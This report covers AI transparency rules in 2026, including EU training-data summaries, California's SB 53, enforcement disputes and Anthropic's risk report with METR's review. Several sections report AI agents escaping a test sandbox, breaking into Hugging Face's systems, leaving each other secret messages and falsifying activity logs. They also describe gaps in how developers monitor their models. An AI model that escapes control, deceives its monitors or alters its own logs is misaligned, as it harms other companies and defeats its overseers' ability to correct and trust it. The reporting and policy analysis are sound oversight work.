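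Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed a way to grade the summaries before the large developers had published any. They split the template into small items and wrote 242 tests, such as checking whether the developer's name and contact details are both present. The tests cover transparency, meaning that the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and usefulness, meaning that readers can find the document, understand it and act on it.

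An evaluator gives each item 1 point if it is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is not. Important items have a larger weight. In an invented example, a developer names its crawler, an item with a weight of 1, but gives no domain names, an item with a weight of 3. Its score for the two items is

(1 × 1 + 3 × 0) ÷ (1 + 3) = 25%

The evaluators average the results by section and convert them to grades from A+ to F. They skip questions that do not apply, so a developer that used no synthetic data is not marked down for leaving the details of such data blank.

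In January 2026, researchers searched for training data summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found none. They found four from smaller developers, plus a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled one. The team has continued grading in AI Accountability Lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*. The table combines the original five results with some later grades.

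| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **January 2026** | | | |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |
| **Early December 2026** | | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
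| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |

In the Phi-4 document, Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Bria, by contrast, did well partly because it trained only on licensed data and so had little to disclose.

The grades have limits. One person scored each summary and a second checked the result, so the study has no independent second score. The evaluators also counted optional fields as compulsory, so a poor grade doesn't prove a breach of the law. They had no access to the training data and could judge an entry's correctness only from documents. An A for Apertus therefore shows that its developers filled in the form well, but the information is still self-reported.

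Developers seem to have responded more to approaching enforcement than to the duty itself. The first version of OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 is dated 30 July 2026, three days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, and British departments had similarly published most of their algorithm records as a deadline approached. The lab had found 39 summaries by early August and 80 by early December, when it still listed 46 models as missing one. Models from IBM and Writer are on that list, although both companies finished in the top three of the transparency index. The list is preliminary, and the lab may have overlooked some summaries because developers often put them on hard-to-find pages.

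The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests concerned security, safety and copyright, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

### Three fallacies about data transparency

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that laws like these rest on three mistaken assumptions: that the facts they require will serve the lawmakers' purpose, that companies will report those facts accurately, and that publication will change what companies do. It calls the resulting problems the specification gap, the enforcement gap and the impact gap.

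To explain the specification gap, they distinguish several levels of transparency.

| Level | What outsiders get | Question they could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset information | A description of size, sources and contents | Does the data include copyrighted books? |
| Supply-chain information | An account of how the developer obtained the data | Did it buy licences? |
| Membership access | A yes or no for a particular document | Is my book in the data? |
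| Subset access | Samples or parts of the data | What does the material look like? |
| Full access | The whole dataset | What else is in there? |

Disclosures under California's AB 2013 and the EU summary only describe the data and its origins, while copyright holders mostly want to know whether a developer used a particular work. A developer could answer all 12 of AB 2013's questions fully and honestly, and a novelist would still not know whether her novel was in the data. Disclosure also fails at the more modest aim of letting consumers compare products when companies publish a single general statement for everything they sell.

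It fits the EU template less well. A complete list of the most-scraped domains would show many website owners that a developer had used their site heavily, and naming the exact version of Common Crawl would narrow the search further. Much of the trouble in the EU comes from developers who leave these fields vague, a failure of enforcement that the AI Office could correct without a new law.

The enforcement gap is harder to close when a developer gives a clear but false answer. Shen and colleagues explain that outsiders can rarely check such an answer by questioning the model. A model can learn from a text without ever repeating it, and nothing in its output shows whether the people in the data gave their consent. Checking a list of sources involves two measures:

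precision = disclosed sources that the developer really used ÷ all disclosed sources

recall = used sources that the developer disclosed ÷ all used sources

Suppose a developer discloses ten genuine sources and omits another 30. The disclosure has a precision of 100% and a recall of 25%. Researchers with the ten datasets may be able to confirm that the model was trained on them, but they would have to guess what to test for to find the other 30. The EU is better placed than California to find such omissions, since the AI Office can request the technical documentation and compare it with the public summary. The office can verify that a developer filled in the template correctly but will not check individual works, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*.

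There is little evidence yet on the impact gap. The large developers' EU summaries are only a few months old, and nobody has shown that any company dropped a source or paid for a licence because of one. New York's bias audits support Shen and colleagues' view, since few job seekers could find or use them. But copyright holders are better placed than job seekers, because publishers and collecting societies can afford lawyers to read a seven-page summary and can go to court over what they find.

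The best reply to Shen and colleagues relies on those intermediaries. A summary can be worth publishing even if it doesn't settle a dispute, because it can give lawyers and journalists a lead and it commits the company to an account that a court or regulator can later check against internal files. When a developer names a public dataset, researchers can also inspect it. Whitmer and Rashkovich point out that outside researchers found child sexual abuse material in a dataset used to train an early image generator only because they had access to it. A description such as "publicly available images" would not have told them which dataset to inspect. The reply therefore holds for summaries that name their sources, as some from the smaller developers do, but not for most of the statements that the largest companies have published.

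### A photographer and a patient

Suppose a photographer in Lyon has posted her pictures on her website since 2015, and her brother once described his illness on a public patients' forum. Both want to know whether OpenAI used their material. The table shows what each could do with the documents.

| Document | The photographer | Her brother |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency index | Compare companies' openness before she licenses her work to one | Compare companies before he signs up with one |
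| California statement | Learn that OpenAI trains on images and that some of its data may be under copyright | Learn that the data may include personal information, and find the portal for requesting its removal from ChatGPT's answers |
| EU public summary | Block GPTBot from her site | Ask the forum to block GPTBot, and switch off training on his own chats |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Nothing, unless a company passes it on | Nothing, unless a company passes it on |
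| Technical documentation | Nothing, since only authorities can request it | Nothing, since only authorities can request it |

Blocking the crawler is the most useful step, but it protects only what the crawler has not yet collected and does not remove her pictures from a finished model. She could also search Common Crawl for her website, though OpenAI mentions only text from that archive. A match would show that her captions were available, not that OpenAI had used them or her photographs. If she sued, she would have to prove that the company used her pictures and that it infringed her rights.

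Her brother can also ask a company what data it holds about him, a right people have under privacy laws in Europe and California. Researchers at two Californian universities sent such requests to companies including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. None of the replies addressed the question about training data, according to the NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*. He could ask a chatbot about himself, but a reply without personal details would prove little. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models not to repeat personal data they may have picked up in training. This protects his privacy but also makes it harder for him to discover that the data is there.

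Both need a yes-or-no answer about particular material, which Shen and colleagues call membership access. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), as introduced, would have moved toward this for copyright owners. An owner who did not receive the required list of materials or notice from a developer could have sued for at least $1,000 per violation. *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025) reports that OpenAI's copyright policy counsel urged lawmakers not to require such disclosures and pointed to the company's growing cooperation with copyright holders.

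Membership access, which lets people ask whether their work or personal data was used in training, has technical difficulties. Developers would have to decide whether a cropped photograph or a quoted paragraph counts as a match, and the same text may have reached them from a dozen websites. The trade-secret objection is much weaker against membership access than against a full list of sources, because a competitor would learn almost nothing from an answer about one photographer's website. A competitor would have to ask about millions of works to work out what the dataset contains, and a developer could prevent this by answering only people who can show that the work or personal data is their own.

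## California's frontier AI law: public reports and incident reports to the state

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 after its state senate bill number, addresses the dangers of the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The state's training-data law, AB 2013, produces only public statements, but some of the reports SB 53 requires go to the state in confidence. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the full text.

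### Which developers must report

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Engineers often estimate the operations in a training run with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

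Training a hypothetical model with 600 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold. If its developer then used another 4 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.12 × 10²⁶ and the law would apply.

A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The table shows what each kind of company must produce and who receives it.

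| Document | Who produces it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days |
| Basic facts about a model | All frontier developers | The public | By the model's release |
| Summary of risk assessments for a model | Large developers | The public | By the model's release |
| Summary of risks from the company's own use of its models | Large developers | The state | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
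| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | The state | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Warning of imminent danger to life or of serious injury | All frontier developers | The police or another suitable authority | Within 24 hours |

Outsiders can't always tell whether a smaller developer has crossed the computing threshold, because companies seldom disclose how much computing power they use. New York's hiring law has a similar weakness. California's legislators told the state's Department of Technology to review the thresholds every year and to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

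### What the public can read

A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The legal definition of such a risk is narrow. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do one of the following:

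- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes harm that a chatbot does to its users one at a time, however many users it has. SB 53 does not require a framework for harm of this kind. At least eight states are suing OpenAI over such harm, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

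The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. But a company that fails to follow its own published framework violates the law.

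A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions. Most of this would appear on an ordinary product page. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took under the framework. They can put all of this in a system card. A company doesn't have to publish a report for a model that it uses only internally or shares only with outside testers.

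Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can see that something is missing, as they can in the British record of the Universal Credit model. But because SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments, a company can leave an awkward test result out of the summary without redacting anything, and then it doesn't have to disclose the omission. The main protection against this is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

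### What only the state receives

The confidential reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates California's response to disasters. Large developers send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, which cover some of what the public reports leave out. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect developers to be the first and most sophisticated users of their own models, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. They also point out that if a company has to report only the assessments it carries out, and no law sets a standard for how thorough they must be, the company has a reason to do fewer of them or do them badly.

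Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", which cover certain deaths, injuries and disasters, and one kind of deception by a model. They have to give only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. Members of the public can file reports too.

California's constitution gives people a right of access to government records, so legislators had to justify keeping these reports secret. They said the reports may contain information that, if made public, could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. This reason is persuasive in the first days after an incident. If a model broke into a company through a software flaw that other companies had not yet fixed, a public report could help criminals use the same flaw. The reason is weaker a year later, when everyone has fixed the flaw and secrecy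 mostly protects the developer's reputation. But SB 53 sets no date after which the reports become public.

Starting in January 2027, the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report that combines information from the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. Few companies train models large enough for the law to cover, so Cal OES may have to leave out most of the detail to keep them anonymous.

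Cal OES and the Attorney General may share incident reports and reports from employees with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The law does not include summaries of risks from internal use among the reports they may share, and Cal OES must restrict access to these summaries to staff with a specific need to see them. Arnold and Llerena find such limits in state laws confusing, because the summaries are a likely source of information on national security, which is mainly a federal responsibility.

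### Whistleblowers and fines

SB 53 also protects some employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Frontier developers may not stop them from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee proves that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

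These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They would cover an engineer who tests whether models can escape control, but not a salesman who learns that the company skipped the test, though California's general whistleblower law might protect him. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed the group this way. The narrowing matters because an employee's evidence is one of the few kinds of information under SB 53 that the company does not select.

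Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. The maximum fine for a violation is 0.2% of the minimum revenue for a large developer. SB 53 sets no fine for smaller frontier developers, although they too must publish basic reports and report incidents.

### "Trust but verify"

Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their 2025 *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), explains the reasoning behind this approach and advises on putting it into practice.

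They start from what they call an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that legislating early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Because AI companies hold much of the relevant expertise, the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators use the results to write better rules later.

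Some of the report's contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. One writer now works at Cal OES and another at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves are not a reason to dismiss the report's argument.

As written, SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. Cal OES must review the incident reports it receives, but the law gives it no power to inspect a model, demand files or order a test. Developers have to describe how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to hire any. The Attorney General can investigate and sue under his general powers, and journalists and campaigners can compare what companies publish. Both checks were tested in the law's first year.

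### The Midas Project's allegation

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, first accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in February 2026, over the release of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute concerned a sentence in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main internal safety policy, about when a model with high cyber risk needs extra safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that such a model needs the safeguards only if it can also work independently for long periods, which OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. OpenAI called the Midas Project's interpretation wrong but admitted that its own wording was "ambiguous".

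In May, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. One section covers risk tiers for four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. According to Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026), OpenAI commits to assessing each new model in all four categories and assigning it a tier from one to three in each. Every tier has its own safeguards.

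The Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had not done this and had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year. Forlini reports that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contain no tiers and no sections matching the four categories.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document shows how its practices fit specific regulations. OpenAI had assessed the new models under the Preparedness Framework and given Astra the highest cyber rating, "critical".

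This reply is stronger for some categories than others. A reader who wants to know how dangerous Astra is as a hacking tool learns at least as much from a rating of "critical" as from a tier of three. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so OpenAI's ratings under it would not cover that risk.

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework and, separately, to publish summaries of the assessments it carries out under that framework. Anyone can check whether a system card includes a tier. If it doesn't, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned one and left it out or never assigned one. OpenAI might also argue that its existing assessments are equivalent to assigning tiers. No court or agency has ruled on the allegation.

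The Midas Project, a small organisation, could make its case without an inside source or access to a model. It compared the commitment that the law required OpenAI to publish with the company's public system cards. The researchers who searched for New York's bias audits could not infer a violation from a missing audit, because the employer might have been exempt.

But the same mechanism gives companies a reason to promise less. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune. OpenAI's four categories and three tiers gave its critics twelve specific combinations to look for. A company that had promised only to "consider relevant risks as appropriate" would have given them nothing to compare. OpenAI could also withdraw the tiers, though it would have to publish the change and justify it within 30 days.

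### An incident below the threshold

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped an isolated test environment during an internal test of hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for the test answers. One of the models involved was unreleased. According to KQED, Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the intrusion, days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

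SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident to the state. According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The table compares the incident with the four kinds of event that developers must report.

| Critical safety incident | The July incident |
|---|---|
| Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights, causing death or injury | No known deaths or injuries |
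| Harm from a catastrophic risk, with more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage | Far less damage |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | No known deaths or injuries |
| A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring | Arguable |

The last kind counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the agents may have deceived OpenAI, but the public facts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The incident arguably met the first condition, because the test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to establish, because the incident caused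 little financial damage and no injuries.

In late August, a report on the incident by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, gave clearer evidence of deception. It found that the agents had left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs. Snow had testified before the report came out, but a Cal OES spokesperson later defended the threshold to Mission Local, saying that SB 53 was never intended to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

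Whether the July incident was reportable as a catastrophic risk is still open to argument. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and escapes from the developer's control. The incident involved both, though not on the scale the definition requires. Someone who thinks it makes a larger incident more likely could call it reportable, while someone who looks at the actual damage would not.

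Legislators could avoid this argument with a simpler test. Arnold and Llerena would make developers report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced skill in fields such as hacking and biology, and security failures, even if nobody has been harmed. They object that officials often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or a higher risk until they have the facts, which a report is supposed to supply. Companies would file more reports, but the burden would be small if each report needed only a date and a short description. The state could ask for more when an incident looked serious.

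Even a mandatory report would not have revealed much in this case. OpenAI could have met all four requirements in a paragraph without saying how well it had secured the test environment, how it noticed the breach or whether there had been earlier warnings. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) adds that state laws don't specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep.

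The public learned far more from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures and from METR and Redwood, but OpenAI set the limits of the two groups' review. The review covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded, so they could describe what the agents did but not judge whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

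New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law, so the July incident would raise the same doubts in all three states. New York gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days, but the shorter deadline only matters for incidents they are required to report.

### The investigation and the lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September 2026. At the end of that month he served OpenAI with a subpoena, which the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, the subpoena was meant to compel OpenAI to give more details about the security of its models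 and the risks they pose. A subpoena lets the state ask the questions that METR and Redwood had agreed not to ask, and OpenAI can't decide by itself which ones to answer.

On 16 November, Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court for public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without proper safeguards, misled the public about safety, and lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He wants the court to order the company to change its practices and give up the profits from them.

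OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic and Meta did disclose similar incidents shortly after OpenAI. Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, its stronger safeguards and its cooperation with Bonta's office.

The case was less than three weeks old in early December, and Bonta's claims remain allegations. Neither Barmann nor Boone mentions a claim under SB 53 itself. The complaint could still rely on SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that violate other laws. Bonta had practical reasons to use older, broader laws. SB 53 lets him seek fines of up to $1 million per violation but gives him no express power to make a company change how it tests its models.

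Bonta also complained in the suit that OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations" leave the extent of its violations unknown. OpenAI can fairly answer that it disclosed the July incident even though state officials thought no report was due. Arnold and Llerena had warned that under a mostly voluntary system, companies that disclose more attract more scrutiny than those that stay quiet. Other developers may well draw that lesson from the lawsuit, whatever the court decides.

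### Should companies write their own rules?

SB 53's critics object most to letting developers write their own rules without requiring an outside check. SB 1047 would have required annual third-party audits and the ability to shut a model down. According to another California Assembly analysis, a July 2025 version of SB 53 still required annual audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, but delayed them so that enough auditors could be ready. The final law does not include this audit requirement. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weaker text to lobbying by the technology industry.

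Without audits, even the legislators who oversee the law can't say how well it works. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing. An auditor with access to OpenAI's files could have quickly checked whether the company had assigned the missing tiers.

An audit would not solve the whole problem, however. If auditors check a company only against its own framework, a company with a vague framework will pass. New York City's experience shows that a compulsory audit can be nearly useless when the rules don't specify what evidence the auditor must examine. Audits would need some minimum standards, which legislators deliberately left out of SB 53.

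Defenders of the law reply that nobody knew enough in 2025 to set those standards. The July incident partly supports them. Legislators wrote one fixed rule, the definition of a critical safety incident, and within seven months the first major case fell outside it. Detailed safety standards written the same year might have proved just as inadequate.

But the incident also weakens the claim that SB 53 can adapt. Newsom's office told Mission Local that the law was designed to be updated as threats change, but the Department of Technology's yearly review covers only the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." Cal OES can accept equivalent federal reporting rules in place of California's, but only the legislature can widen the definition of an incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest giving an agency narrow authority to adjust the reporting rules, which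 would keep the flexibility that the law's defenders value without leaving every choice to the companies.

SB 53 was also supposed to produce evidence for later rules, but it has produced little public evidence so far. The published frameworks and system cards gave the Midas Project something to compare. The reports to the state may contain useful information, but the public won't know until the first yearly overview, due from January 2027. The facts that changed the debate in 2026 came from a hacked company, voluntary disclosures and a review that OpenAI allowed. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a first step and accept that California needs stronger ways to evaluate models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

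OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face, but it might not cover a model that interferes only with its own developer's monitoring. In October, according to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported agents capable of such interference.

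California is considering much broader requirements. In September, Newsom ordered agencies to draw up new AI safety plans (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) summarises the recommendations that followed on 18 November. The state would set baseline standards instead of leaving them to the companies, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Developers would have to report more kinds of incident, and the state could order an emergency shutdown. None of this is law yet, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, 2026, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*).

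## Developers' risk reports: one outside review and one disclosed training error

Anthropic periodically publishes a risk report under its own safety policy, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The report is far more detailed than California requires, and the August 2026 edition runs to 186 pages. Outside reviewers read a fuller version of one section than the public did, which made them trust part of it less. Two months later, Google disclosed a training error that had taught a model not to mention its shortcuts.

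### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July 2026, including Model 2, an unreleased model that only its staff use. One section concerns "misalignment in high-stakes settings". A model is misaligned, roughly, if its processing includes something that could influence its output and that a reasonable person who fully understood it would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Honest mistakes and sloppy code don't count. Anthropic considers eight ways such a model could contribute to a catastrophe, including undermining safety research, hiding flaws in code and copying itself out of the company's control.

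The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through the argument claim by claim. Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds and adds up the risk from each:

risk from one kind = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim about the danger | Anthropic's claim about safeguards |
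|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely to prevent a catastrophe |
| Unknown and present in most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe |
| Unknown and present only in particular situations | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely to prevent a catastrophe |

Much of this depends on the further claim that the models lack strong "covert capabilities". Anthropic thinks they are bad at working out a complicated plan without writing it down in their reasoning, and bad at disguising what they do. If that is wrong, misalignment is more likely to have gone undetected in the company's tests and to get past its safeguards, so two factors in the formula rise together. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would then fail.

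Anthropic would have called the risk "very low" based on these claims alone, but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. That was higher than its February rating, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### The reviewers and their terms

Three researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They relied only on the company's internal version, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and call their review "relatively lightweight". METR had more evidence for its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), because Anthropic also answered written questions and let the reviewers interview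 staff.

Anthropic chose to work with METR. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, can also request an outside review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not requested one for this report. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

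Anthropic has a different arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic admits pooled or government funding would be better. METR has no fee to lose, but it still depends on developers for access and can't do this kind of work at a company that stops inviting it.

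### Low risk, for a different reason

The METR reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, not on Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well.

The agreement is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because a conclusion that depends on models being weak has to be reconsidered for each stronger model. Model 2 was only somewhat more capable than Anthropic's Mythos 5 overall, but it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers. Evidence that safeguards work on a model trying to evade them would justify more confidence.

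Jurkovic and colleagues also called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% suspicion that the risk is high, and that Anthropic's methods correctly give a verdict of "low" 95% of the time when the risk really is low. How far a "low" verdict should reassure her depends on how often the methods would also give it when the risk is high:

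remaining suspicion = (10% × miss rate) ÷ (10% × miss rate + 90% × 95%)

If the methods miss a high risk 5% of the time, her suspicion falls to about 0.6%. If they miss it 60% of the time, it falls only to about 6.6%. Both results are compatible with a best guess of "low", but only 0.6% comes close to ruling out a high risk. The miss rate is hard to measure because nobody has a collection of dangerously misaligned models to test the methods on. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual, and Anthropic lists among its report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

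### What the public version left out

The withheld examples led METR's reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the published report would therefore have overestimated the monitoring and had no way to discover the error.

Anthropic may still have acted in good faith. In an earlier 2026 report, it gave two grounds for redacting text: publishing it could increase the risk of misuse, or it was too commercially sensitive for the public benefit to justify publication. Describing what monitoring missed can help people evade it and is usually riskier than describing what it caught, so a company that applies the misuse rule honestly will tend to redact accounts of its failures.

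Suppose an internal report describes ten incidents, of which monitoring caught six and missed four. The company redacts three of the four misses because they reveal a gap it has not yet closed. Public readers see that monitoring caught six of seven incidents, or 86%, while the true figure is 60%. Where secrecy allows, SB 53 requires a note on what kind of information is missing. Readers still could not tell from that note, or from black bars, whether monitoring had caught or missed the redacted incidents.

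An outside reviewer who has read both the full and redacted versions of a risk report can tell the public whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic gave METR all the text redacted from its pilot report and asked it to judge this (Anthropic, 2025). For a March 2026 review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR received a version with five passages that were withheld from the public (METR, 2026). Such a reviewer can also say whether the hidden evidence supports or weakens the report's claims without disclosing that evidence, as METR did for monitoring in October 2025.

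The public already had one reason to doubt Anthropic's monitoring. On 30 July, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic found the incidents only after those at OpenAI prompted it to search about 141,000 old transcripts, so he doubts its assurance that it would notice a model misbehaving. His objection is fair about the company's attention, but the late discovery is weaker evidence about a model's ability to hide misbehaviour, because a model that believes it is in a simulation has little reason to conceal an attack it was asked to carry out.

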